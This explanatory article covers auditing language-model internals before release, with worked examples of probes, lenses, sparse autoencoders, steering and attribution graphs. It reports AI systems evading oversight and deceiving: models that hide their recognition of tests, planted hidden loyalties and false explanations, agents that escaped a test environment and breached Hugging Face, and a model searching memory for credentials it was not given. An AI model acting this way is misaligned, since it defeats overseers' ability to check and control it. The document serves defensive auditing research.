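# Interpretability as a safety condition: auditing the internals of AI models before deployment

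## What it means to audit a model's internals before release

Interpretability is the study of how a trained AI model turns its input into its output. Developers of the most capable models already test them before release, mainly by setting them tasks and looking at the answers. An audit of a model's internals also examines the computation that produced those answers. If done well enough, such an audit might reveal that a model gives good answers for bad reasons, and a developer or regulator might require one before release. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can do these audits well enough yet and how much weight to give the results. Most of the work so far concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents.

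### Learned models and written software

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so when a payroll program pays somebody twice, an engineer can find the faulty line in the source code and change it. A language model also has source code, but it is fairly short and sets out little more than a long sequence of arithmetic. One model is good at French and another at chemistry because the arithmetic uses different numbers, which are set by a training process. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

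These numbers are the model's weights, and a large model has many billions of them. During training, a computer feeds the model text, compares the model's prediction of what comes next with what actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Later rounds of training adjust the weights again to favour answers that people or other models score highly. Nobody writes down the steps the model will follow to reach an answer at any point in this process.

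The model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, often thousands long. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which does more arithmetic on them. An activation is the list that the model computes at one layer for one token. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer computes a result from the list it receives and adds it to that list. This running total is called the residual stream, and the model uses its final state to score every possible next token. Most auditing tools start from the activations, which, unlike the weights, change with every prompt.

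Having every number in a model is not much help by itself. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which nine o'clock plus five hours makes two o'clock. A person would add the numbers and subtract twelve. The network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break signals into waves. Its correct answers gave no hint of this method, and researchers worked it out only afterwards. Some image models have identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them, which works on holiday photographs but presumably less well on photographs of fish in the sea.

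### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron is, roughly, one of the numbers in an activation. Neurons rarely match human concepts cleanly, and many are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things. An auditor therefore can't simply wait for a model to do something odd and check whether any of the active neurons stand for something suspicious. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes this method as the plan for an ideal world and rejects it for this reason.

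The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea that a network represents a concept as a direction. An activation with only two numbers can be pictured as a point on a sheet of paper, and a feature as an arrow from the centre of the sheet that tends to be active when a particular concept is present. The distance of the point along the arrow shows how strongly the concept is present. Two arrows at right angles do not interfere with each other, but the sheet has no room for a third at right angles to both, so a third concept has to overlap with at least one of them.

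*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of three concepts. Suppose they are French, medicine and sarcasm, and that their arrows have length 1 and lie in a plane, 120° apart. A point at the tip of one arrow then reads as 1 along that arrow and −½ along each of the other two. If the network sets negative readings to zero, a common step in neural networks, only the reading of 1 remains.

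| Concepts present, each at strength 1 | Readings for French, medicine, sarcasm | After setting negatives to zero |
|---|---|---|
| French only | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| French and medicine | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The reading is exact when one concept is present and half what it should be when two are. When all three are present, the arrows cancel and the point returns to the centre, so no method can distinguish this case from one in which no concepts are present.

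The same picture shows why individual neurons are hard to interpret. If the French arrow lies along the first axis, French is at (1, 0), medical text at (−0.5, 0.87) and sarcasm at (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron responds to all three concepts. The second goes up for medical text, goes down for sarcasm and doesn't respond to French. Neither neuron has a meaning that a person could label, even though the three concepts are distinct.

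This arrangement works well when concepts are rare, because rare concepts seldom occur together and interfere with each other. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to store five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Language contains many rare concepts, and a real model's activations have thousands of dimensions, which allow vastly more nearly perpendicular directions than there are dimensions.

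These were toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far the results carry over to real ones. Mixed neurons also do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two concepts lie along perpendicular directions and both directions are rotated by 45°, each neuron responds to both concepts even though the directions still do not overlap. Either way, an auditor needs to read directions, and a trained model does not come with a list of them.

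### Access, tests and audits

Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box methods also read or change its internals. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) takes these terms from security and software testing, along with "grey-box" for partial access, such as access to the probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens. It adds its own term, "outside-the-box access", for access to the material around the model (training data, documentation, code and the developer's own test results). *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) instead counts training data as part of white-box access. The difference matters when somebody credits interpretability with a success, because an auditor who found the problem by reading the training data did not need the model's activations.

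*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit, because it works whatever the model is like inside and its results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. The first reason still holds, but the second has been weakened by evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, warns in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that a deceptive model with this ability could behave well in the test and differently after release. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the policy think tank IAPS, reports UK government tests of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model since overtaken by newer ones. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, so an auditor reading only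 its answers would have missed nearly all of it.

Casper and colleagues raise an older objection that applies even if the model cannot detect that it is being tested. Testers cannot try every possible input, so they choose the ones that seem relevant and miss failures that ordinary test sets do not trigger. The standard example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input sets off.

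More access does not always make an audit better. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small networks as auditors and varied their size, the number of queries they could make and how far they could see into a target model. For estimating a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups, extra queries and computing power mattered more than access, which makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs. Access mattered more for detecting manipulated audit evidence and lies. For lies, the first hidden layer was the crucial one, and further access did not always help when the auditor had not trained on that kind of lie.

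Testing a model means giving it inputs and scoring its outputs. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes an audit as weighing all the available evidence, including test results, against a stated claim. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use the word for a systematic examination by a qualified party that gives other people assurance, and they have whole companies in mind. Alignment auditing is narrower and concerns models. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, define it as investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviours. A pre-deployment audit in this sense investigates whether a model has unwanted behaviours or goals before it is released. It may use black-box methods, white-box methods or both, and the auditors may work for the developer or for someone else, though Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing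 AI Behavior*, would call a product team's check of its own product an evaluation rather than an audit.

### Explaining, discovering and ruling out

An audit may be meant to explain a behaviour somebody has already seen, to discover a problem nobody has noticed, or to show that there is no problem.

Explaining a known behaviour is the easiest task, because an auditor with a prompt that reliably produces the behaviour can look at what is active in the model while it happens. In Anthropic's experiment, researchers trained a model to exploit the supposed errors of a reward model, which is a second model that scores answers during training. One supposed error was giving higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate, and the trained model added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong. Other researchers, who did not know about the training, were given one such quirk and had to find its cause.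 Finding a suspicious feature shows only that the concept is present, and Shi and colleagues rank this well below evidence that the network uses it. To test whether the network uses the feature, an auditor can switch it off and check whether the model stops adding chocolate. Anthropic's researchers did this kind of test and found that features about reward-model errors were responsible.

This experiment used a model organism and an auditing game, which most of the evidence on auditing depends on. A model organism is a model that researchers have trained to have a known flaw so that they can try auditing methods on it. In an auditing game, investigators who do not know the planted flaw try to find it.

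Outside the laboratory, explaining a model's behavior means investigating incidents, and investigators may lack the access they need. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers had seven pre-agreed questions to answer and could not query the main model involved.

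When discovering, an auditor has no starting point. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 model organisms, each with one of 14 behaviours, and trained them not to confess when asked. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation. Others, such as a secret loyalty to a particular country, may appear only when the right subject comes up. An auditor who does not know the subject has to search possible prompts, the model's internal features, or both, and then recognise the answer among many things that are merely odd. A single find is enough, though, and the auditor can then test it with the same checks used for explaining.

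Finding real flaws is even harder than finding those in auditing games, where investigators at least know there is something to find. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study of auditing and monitoring, notes that problems the model has no introspective awareness of, such as an isolated backdoor, are usually much harder to catch.

Finding a problem takes only one bad example, but ruling one out is a claim about everything the model might do, which no number of good examples can prove. Elhage and colleagues thought the most promising way to rule out a problem was to list every feature in a model. With a complete list, one could begin to argue that the model has no mechanism for, say, deliberate deception. Elhage and colleagues called the list a significant step towards such a claim, but not enough to establish it. The account of the model's features would also have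 to hold for inputs unlike any the researchers had studied.

Even a feature on the list may be hard to detect. Suppose two rare concepts share a single dimension, one raising its value and the other lowering it. Shi and colleagues show that a linear reading, the simplest kind, can never account for more than half of the variation in either concept, while a reading that separates positive from negative values becomes nearly perfect as the concepts become rarer. An auditor who used only the linear reading might conclude that the model did not properly represent either concept.

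A clean audit means that particular people using particular methods found no flaws, so its value depends on how often those methods catch flaws that exist. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in ten has a serious hidden flaw, and that an audit catches half of such flaws and never raises a false alarm. A clean result then lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 5%. If the audit catches nine in ten, the chance falls to about 1%. Researchers can estimate the catch rate using model organisms, which are models with deliberately planted flaws, provided that those flaws are about as easy to find as natural ones.

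### Three meanings of "safety condition"

To call internal inspection a condition of safe release can mean at least three things, and they ask very different amounts of the tools.

The strictest version is a gate, meaning that a developer can't release a model unless it has passed an inspection. If passing means that the model has no dangerous goals, auditors would have to rule such goals out, which nobody can currently do. If it means that auditors applied an agreed set of methods and resolved whatever they found, a developer could meet the requirement, but the public would get much less assurance than the word "passed" suggests.

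A second possibility is to require the inspection but treat its results as only part of the evidence. The developer must inspect the model's internals and report its findings, and whoever decides on the release weighs the report alongside behavioural tests and the safeguards around the model. A worrying finding might delay the release or be outweighed by other evidence, but skipping the inspection would break the rules. The inspection is worthwhile here even if it can only help explain the model's behaviour and discover problems. A duty to inspect is stronger than a right of access. Apollo Research notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models already counts activations, where appropriate, as part of adequate access for a developer's own evaluators.

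Inspection can also be simply good practice, something a careful developer does when it seems likely to be useful, and would do more thoroughly when the stakes are higher. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests that black-box access might be enough for outside evaluators when a developer makes a minor update, and that white-box access might be appropriate when a model has a step-change in capabilities or a release decision depends on the results. If inspection is only good practice, a developer could follow that advice for one model, ignore it for the next and release both.

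## Finding concepts in a model's activations

If concepts are directions in activation space, an auditor needs a way to find them. An auditor who already suspects a particular concept, such as deception, can collect examples of it and use linear probes or contrastive vectors to find the corresponding direction. An auditor with no particular concept in mind can use the logit lens to translate an activation into words, or train a sparse autoencoder to produce a long list of directions to look through. These tools only read the model's activations, but steering changes them, so an auditor can use it to test whether a direction affects what the model does.

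### Linear probes

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a chosen concept from activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a wave of probing studies between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tried to read concepts such as sentence length and parts of grammar from language models. Safety researchers now use the same method to look for lies.

To build a probe, an auditor collects texts and labels each by whether it contains the concept. The auditor then runs the model on every text, without changing its weights, and records the activation at a chosen layer and token. The simplest probe is the average activation for texts that contain the concept minus the average for texts that don't.

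Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and activations average (2, 1) when the model lies and (0, 1) when it answers honestly. Subtracting the honest average from the lying average gives the direction (2, 0). To score an activation, the auditor multiplies each of its numbers by the matching number in the direction and adds the results. The point halfway between the two averages is (1, 1), which scores 2, so the auditor uses 2 as the threshold. A new activation of (1.5, 3) scores 2 × 1.5 + 0 × 3 = 3, and the auditor flags it as a possible lie. An activation of (0.5, 3) scores 1 and passes. The second number doesn't affect the score, because its average is the same in both groups.

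*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) calls this a mass-mean probe. It uses nothing but the averages, which can be a poor guide. Suppose the lies were (4, 3) and (0, −1) and the honest answers were (2, 3) and (−2, −1). The averages are the same as before, but the probe now gets two of the four wrong:

| Activation | True label | Score along (2, 0), threshold 2 | Score along (1, −1), threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
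| (4, 3) | Lie | 8, flagged | 1, flagged |
| (0, −1) | Lie | 0, missed | 1, flagged |
| (2, 3) | Honest | 4, wrongly flagged | −1, passed |
| (−2, −1) | Honest | −4, passed | −1, passed |

The direction (1, −1) gets all four right. Logistic regression can find directions like this because it trains on every example. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that this helps when the averages do not separate the groups well. The version in *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, gives each activation h a score s = w · h + b, after some rescaling, where w is the direction and b sets the threshold. Each training example adds log(1 + e^(−ys)) to the loss, where y is 1 for a falsehood and −1 otherwise. A score of 1 adds 0.31 if the text is a falsehood and 1.31 if it isn't. Training adjusts w and b to minimize the average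 loss.

A trained probe returns one number per activation and takes very little compute to run. Most of the work goes into labelling the examples used to train it. The need for labels also limits what a probe can find. Sharkey and colleagues note that it can only detect concepts that somebody was already looking for and had defined well enough to label.

A probe can also detect something other than the intended concept. Activations have thousands of numbers, so some direction will probably separate a modest set of examples by chance, or because the two groups differ in some irrelevant way. If the test prompts in a probe's training set are longer than the ordinary ones, a probe for evaluation awareness may be measuring length instead. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) checked for this by comparing its probes with classifiers that used only prompt length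 or special tokens, and with random probes that had matching statistics. Sharkey and colleagues recommend testing a probe on examples that differ from its training data in ways that matter for the task.

### Contrastive vectors

An auditor computes a contrastive vector with the same subtraction, but chooses the examples in pairs that are as alike as possible apart from the concept. If all the positive prompts were about banks and all the negative ones about gardens, much of the difference between their averages would reflect those topics. With matched pairs, most of what the prompts have in common cancels out.

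Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports on the model's tests and risks, uses several such vectors. For one, an automated pipeline wrote prompts in which an agent recognises that it is being tested, and similar prompts in which it does not. Anthropic made vectors for emotions from stories about characters who felt them, and vectors for personality traits by prompting models to act with different personalities. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues made an honesty vector from pairs of honest and dishonest responses, using the activation at the last token.

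An auditor can use the resulting direction as a probe or for steering. The method needs no large training run, and another model can write the pairs. But the subtraction gives a direction even if the pairs don't isolate the intended concept. Anthropic made a second evaluation-awareness vector from pairs of prompts that described the same situation, with only one prompt in each pair openly calling it a test. The vector was noisy and agreed only weakly with a different method of reading the same activations. This may be because the prompts in each pair differed in whether they mentioned a test, which is not quite the same as whether the model recognised one.

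### The logit lens

The logit lens needs no examples at all. A language model's last step is to multiply its final activation by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, which contains one direction for every token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, or logit, much as a probe would, and the model converts the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies this last step to an activation from an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

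logit lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here W is the unembedding matrix, norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the method in a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*, which applied it to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The early layers sometimes gave nonsense, but by the middle of the network the guesses for the next word were often sensible. After "GPT-3, an", for example, they included "enormous" and "massive". When the next word was "plasma", repeated from earlier in the text, the right answer appeared only in the last few layers.

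The lens works only if the middle layers represent concepts in the same directions as the last one. This is plausible in a transformer, since each layer adds to a running total, but nothing guarantees it. The post points out that a model could rotate its activations at every layer and still compute the same answers, and the lens would then produce gibberish. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that the lens did badly on several models. On BLOOM and a small version of OPT, its top guess in more than half the layers was often the input token.

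Sharkey and colleagues explain that the lens also misses an activation's indirect effects on the output, which come from what later layers compute from it. Later layers could depend heavily on a direction for deception even if that direction doesn't directly push the model towards the word "deception" or any other.

Belrose and colleagues' remedy, the tuned lens, translates each layer's activations with a learned matrix and offset, chosen to bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final one. Its predictions were much better. But matching the final prediction may be the wrong target for an auditor, who can already see the final output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) sets out the objection that, when a model works through unstated steps, the tuned lens tends to show the final answer early and leave out the steps.

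In July 2026, Anthropic researchers described another refinement, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They calculated how a tiny change to an activation at a given layer would alter the activations in the model's final layer, at that token and later ones, and averaged the results over a thousand prompts. The resulting matrix translates activations at the given layer into words they tend to make the model say, now or later. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", neither of which was in the prompt or the answer.

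The Jacobian lens takes an extra computation to set up, but each reading after that takes little compute. In its basic form it can only return concepts that have a single-token name, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model. A blog post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, found that it did worse than the ordinary logit lens at all 11 layers tested in the smallest GPT-2 and at 22 of 23 in the next size up. Both models are tiny by current standards, so the result may not carry over to large ones.

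### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rebuilds each activation from a few features in a large dictionary. It trains on activations from ordinary text, without labels or a list of concepts to find. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) used the following version on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. The activation is x, and the features are numbered from 1.

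| Part | Formula | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ) | Scores the activation for feature i and sets negative scores to zero |
| Decoder | x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … | Rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its strength fᵢ |
| Loss: reconstruction error | ‖x − x̂‖² | Penalises the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one |
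| Loss: sparsity penalty | λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …) | Penalises the total strength of the active features |

The encoder is in effect a set of probes trained without labelled examples. Training adjusts w, b, c and d to minimize the sum of the two loss terms. The researchers choose the number λ, which sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy.

Both the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty are necessary. The three arrows for French, medicine and sarcasm each have length 1 and are 120° apart, so equal amounts of them cancel out. A text that is in French but is neither medical nor sarcastic has an activation at the tip of the French arrow. The decoder can rebuild this activation exactly with French at strength 1, or with French at 2, medicine at 1 and sarcasm at 1. The reconstruction error is zero either way, but the sparsity penalty is λ for French alone and 4λ for the mixture,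 so the correct description has the lower total loss. With the penalty alone, the best solution would be to switch every feature off.

The penalty includes the length of each direction, ‖dᵢ‖, because otherwise training could halve every strength and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged.

The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. If λ is 0.1, describing the French text with strength 1 gives a loss of 0 + 0.1 = 0.1. Strength 0.95 gives a lower loss, 0.0025 + 0.095 = 0.0975, so training settles there. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) describe several designs meant to avoid this sort of problem. TopK keeps a fixed number of features for each activation, and JumpReLU learns a threshold that a feature must pass to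 count as active.

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on a single layer in the middle of the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. In a sample of ten million tokens, about 65% of the features in the largest SAE were never active.

Even a long list of features is incomplete. Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs trained on general text usually lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat conversations have one. An auditor who finds no feature for a concept therefore can't conclude that the model doesn't represent it. An SAE also rebuilds the activation only approximately, and whatever it leaves out has no label.

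### How features get their labels

An SAE returns numbered directions. To find out what feature 31,164,353 responded to, Templeton and colleagues ran a large amount of text through the model and looked at the 20 passages that activated it most strongly, all of which were about the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature also responded more weakly to other bridges and monuments, so a label based only on the top passages can be narrower than the feature.

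Nobody can label millions of features by hand, so researchers have language models do it. One model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and proposes a label. A model then uses the label to predict where the feature will be active in new text, without seeing the activations. The closer the predictions are to the real activations, the better the label. Templeton and colleagues also had Claude 3 Opus rate about a thousand activating examples for each of a few features by how well they fit the label. It rated the examples with the strongest activations as highly consistent with the label, but the researchers had picked those features because they were easy to interpret.

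Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a feature's label as a hypothesis to test on near misses as well as obvious examples. A feature labelled "deception" should stay inactive when somebody makes an honest mistake. If it activates, it may be a feature for false statements in general, and an auditor who trusted the label would mistake honest errors for deception. They also distinguish a label for what activates a feature from a label for what the feature makes the model write, and the two may differ.

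### From correlation to cause

A high probe score or an active SAE feature shows that an activation contains information about a concept, but the model may not use that information. In the worked example, the first number in the activation separated lies from honest answers. If later layers used only the second number, the probe would be just as accurate, but changing the first number would not affect what the model wrote. Sharkey and colleagues therefore say that researchers should use probes only to generate hypotheses about what the model uses, and then test those hypotheses by intervening.

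Steering is one such intervention. The auditor adds a multiple of a direction to the model's activations, or removes the direction, and runs the rest of the model on the result. The auditor then compares the model's answers with and without the change. For example, adding half of (2, 0) to the activation (0.5, 3) gives (1.5, 3), which moves it from the honest side of the probe's threshold to the lying side. Removing the direction from (1.5, 3) leaves (0, 3). The direction can come from a probe, a contrastive vector or an SAE's decoder.

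Almost any large enough change to a model's activations will alter its behaviour, whatever the direction of the change represents. To tell whether an effect is specific to one direction, an auditor needs to weaken a random direction by the same amount and compare the results. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of tests, and that weakening its evaluation-awareness direction raises this to 12%, while weakening a random direction raises it to 11%. Nearly all of the effect then came from disturbing the model, so the increase is little evidence that the model was behaving well because it recognised the tests.

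Anthropic built its random control vectors from pairs of similarly structured sentences unrelated to safety, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. These vectors are presumably a tougher comparison than random numbers, because the model uses these directions. Anthropic also limited the steering strength to about a tenth of the typical size of an activation, roughly the most it could apply before the model produced noticeable amounts of garbled text.

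An auditor who edits an SAE feature should also leave the original activation in place and add only the difference that the edit makes, as Lamsiyah and colleagues describe. Replacing the whole activation with the SAE's edited reconstruction would remove everything the SAE failed to capture, and this loss alone may change the model's behaviour.

Even a well-controlled effect can be hard to interpret. In one case Anthropic studied, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials it had not been given. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active as it did so. Strengthening this feature strongly suppressed the behaviour rather than encouraging it, often because the model stopped and refused to go on. Weakening the feature also suppressed the behaviour, but in that case the model did the task by ordinary means. Anthropic's explanation is that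 the feature represents both the risky action and the fact that it is bad, and that the second part has the stronger effect when the feature is strong enough. An auditor who had looked only at how often the behaviour occurred would have missed that the two changes suppressed it in different ways.

An intervention can also succeed through a route that the model never normally uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a counterexample of this kind. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0 in ordinary use, but later layers would change the answer if it rose. An auditor suspects that the model represents the concept along the direction (1, 1). To test this, the auditor takes the activation without the concept, (−1, 0), and replaces its part along that direction, (−½, −½), with the corresponding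 part of (1, 0), which is (½, ½). The edited activation is (0, 1). The answer changes because the edit has moved information about the concept from the first number into the second, but the auditor may wrongly conclude that the model normally uses this direction to handle the concept.

The opposite mistake is also possible. If a model has two ways of doing the same thing, removing one may change nothing, even though the model was using it.

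### What the tools cost

A probe or contrastive vector usually takes fewer resources when an auditor already suspects a particular concept. It needs some labelled examples, one run of the model on each, and very little computing power after that. Choosing good examples is the hard part, and the auditor has to do it again for every new concept.

An SAE takes far more computing power to set up. The amount grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, and each SAE covers only the layer it was trained on. The dictionary typically has more parameters than the layer it describes. But *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that training its SAEs took orders of magnitude less computing power than training the original models, which were small. A large developer therefore has the resources to train one. For Claude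 Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained an SAE on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model.

SAEs take more resources but do not necessarily give better results on a known concept. Lamsiyah and colleagues compare two ways of steering a Llama model to answer in a chosen language. Steering with a direction made by subtracting average activations scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while steering with SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

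An SAE is more useful when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. Once it is trained, the auditor can use it to search for any number of concepts, including ones that nobody thought to label. But somebody still has to notice the important feature among millions of others. Anthropic narrowed the search by starting with a list of worrying concepts, such as deception and reward hacking, and using contrastive pairs to find the SAE features that matched them. This left a manageable number of features, but it initially limited the search to concepts that somebody had already named. Anthropic added other features only after noticing them in individual transcripts.

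## Tracing a computation and describing it in words

A probe or an SAE feature can show that a concept is present in an activation, but not where the concept came from or how the model used it. Attribution methods trace the steps between a prompt and an answer. Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders turn an activation into sentences an auditor can read.

### Which inputs drive a decision

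Suppose a model decides whether a request breaks a policy, and an auditor wants to know which details of the request mattered. The auditor could change one detail at a time and run the model again. Gradient attribution estimates all of these effects at once. It works backwards from the output through the layers, calculating how much a tiny change in each input number would change the output. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the weights.

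In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tried this on 720 small models they had trained to follow hidden rules. Each input had ten fields. In one illustration, the answer is "yes" if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Some of the models also learned to give a false explanation, such as that the user was unauthorised and the request was complex. To look for the real reasons, an auditor takes Δ, the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", and e, the list of numbers that represents one token as it enters the model. The token's importance is the length of the gradient, ‖∂Δ/∂e‖, and a field's importance is the total for its tokens. If oversight, logging and risk have the highest totals, the auditor has good reason to doubt the model's explanation.

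Gradient scores reflect how the model uses a field, while some other readings, such as logit-lens scores, mostly reflect which field it is. In a test on car-buying decisions, the field's identity accounted for 47% of the variation in logit-lens scores, and whether the field was in the hidden rule accounted for only another 2%. Whether the field was in the rule accounted for 19% of the variation in gradient scores, and for 56% with a refinement called relevance patching. The practical gain was smaller. An AI agent that saw ten of a model's answers predicted the others about 3 to 5 percentage points more accurately when it also had the gradient or relevance-patching scores.

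Relevance patching is a faster substitute for activation patching. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle et al., 2025) compares the two on sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the shop. John gave a book to", which should end with "Mary". A second prompt swaps the names. In activation patching, researchers run the model on the first prompt but replace one component's activation with its activation from the second. They then measure how far the model's preference moves from "Mary" towards "John". This directly tests whether the component matters, but it takes a separate run for every component.

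Attribution patching estimates the effect of every component from two ordinary runs and one backward calculation:

estimated effect = (activation on second prompt − activation on first prompt) · gradient

A gradient describes tiny changes, so the estimate can go badly wrong for large ones. Suppose the output rises in step with a component's value until both reach 1, and stays at 1 after that. The component is at 3 on the first prompt and 0 on the second, so swapping in the second value lowers the output from 1 to 0. But a tiny change at 3 doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero and the estimated effect is (0 − 3) × 0 = 0. For a step like this, relevance patching replaces the gradient with the output divided by the input, which is ⅓ here. Its estimate is (0 − 3) × ⅓ = −1, which is correct. It is still an approximation. If the second value had been 2, the output would not have changed,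 but relevance patching would have predicted a fall of ⅓.

Relevance patching can be much more accurate than attribution patching in real models. For one type of component in GPT-2 Large, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that the correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.956 with relevance patching and 0.006 with attribution patching.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

These scores show which parts of a model matter for an answer, but not what each part contributes. An attribution graph is meant to show those contributions by linking labeled features, and it depends on a tool called a transcoder.

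Each layer of a transformer has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each token. An SAE describes the activation at one point in the model. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, using a few active features from a large dictionary. Because these features replace the MLP's computation, researchers can trace how one feature affects the next.

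Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. For layer n, with residual stream xₙ:

feature strengths: aₙ = JumpReLU(Eₙxₙ)

predicted MLP output: ŷₙ = D₁→ₙa₁ + D₂→ₙa₂ + … + Dₙ→ₙaₙ

The matrix Eₙ scores the features, and JumpReLU keeps those that pass its threshold. The matrices D turn active features from this layer and earlier ones into a prediction. As with an SAE, training penalises both errors and active features.

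The cross-layer design makes explanations shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", using a separate transcoder for each layer gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version merged into features at the first layer. But merging can hide real steps in the model's computation, such as features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other from layer to layer.

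Swapping every MLP for its transcoder gives a replacement model. The largest one that Ameisen and colleagues built for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. To study a particular prompt, they therefore build a local replacement model. They add back whatever the transcoder got wrong on that prompt, and they fix the attention patterns and the model's rescaling steps at the values they had. The result gives exactly the original output on that prompt, and the direct effect of one feature on another becomes a multiplication:

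effect of feature s on feature t = strength of s × weight from s to t

The total input to a feature is the sum of the effects on it. If a feature for "Digital" has strength 2 and weight 0.6, and a feature for "in an acronym" has strength 1 and weight 0.3, a later feature that depends on both receives 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5, with 80% coming from "Digital".

An attribution graph is a diagram of these effects. Its nodes are the tokens in the prompt, the active features, the transcoder's errors and the possible outputs. A short prompt can produce millions of links, so a program removes the nodes and links that have little influence on the answer. By default, this cuts the number of nodes about tenfold, and the graph explains about 20% less of the model's behaviour. Hundreds of nodes often remain, and researchers group similar ones by hand.

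Ameisen and colleagues made a graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku's computation as it completed the prompt "calc: 36+59=". One path computed the sum's last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Other paths estimated the sum's rough size. The model combined these results to get 95.

The local replacement model matches the original on this prompt by construction, but the two may behave differently if anything changes. Researchers therefore have to test the graph on the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for the final 6, the model output 98, as if it were adding two numbers ending in 9. Reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although adding two numbers ending in 6 would give 92. These results support the claim that the model computes the last digit and the rough size on separate paths, but they don't confirm every detail of how those paths work.

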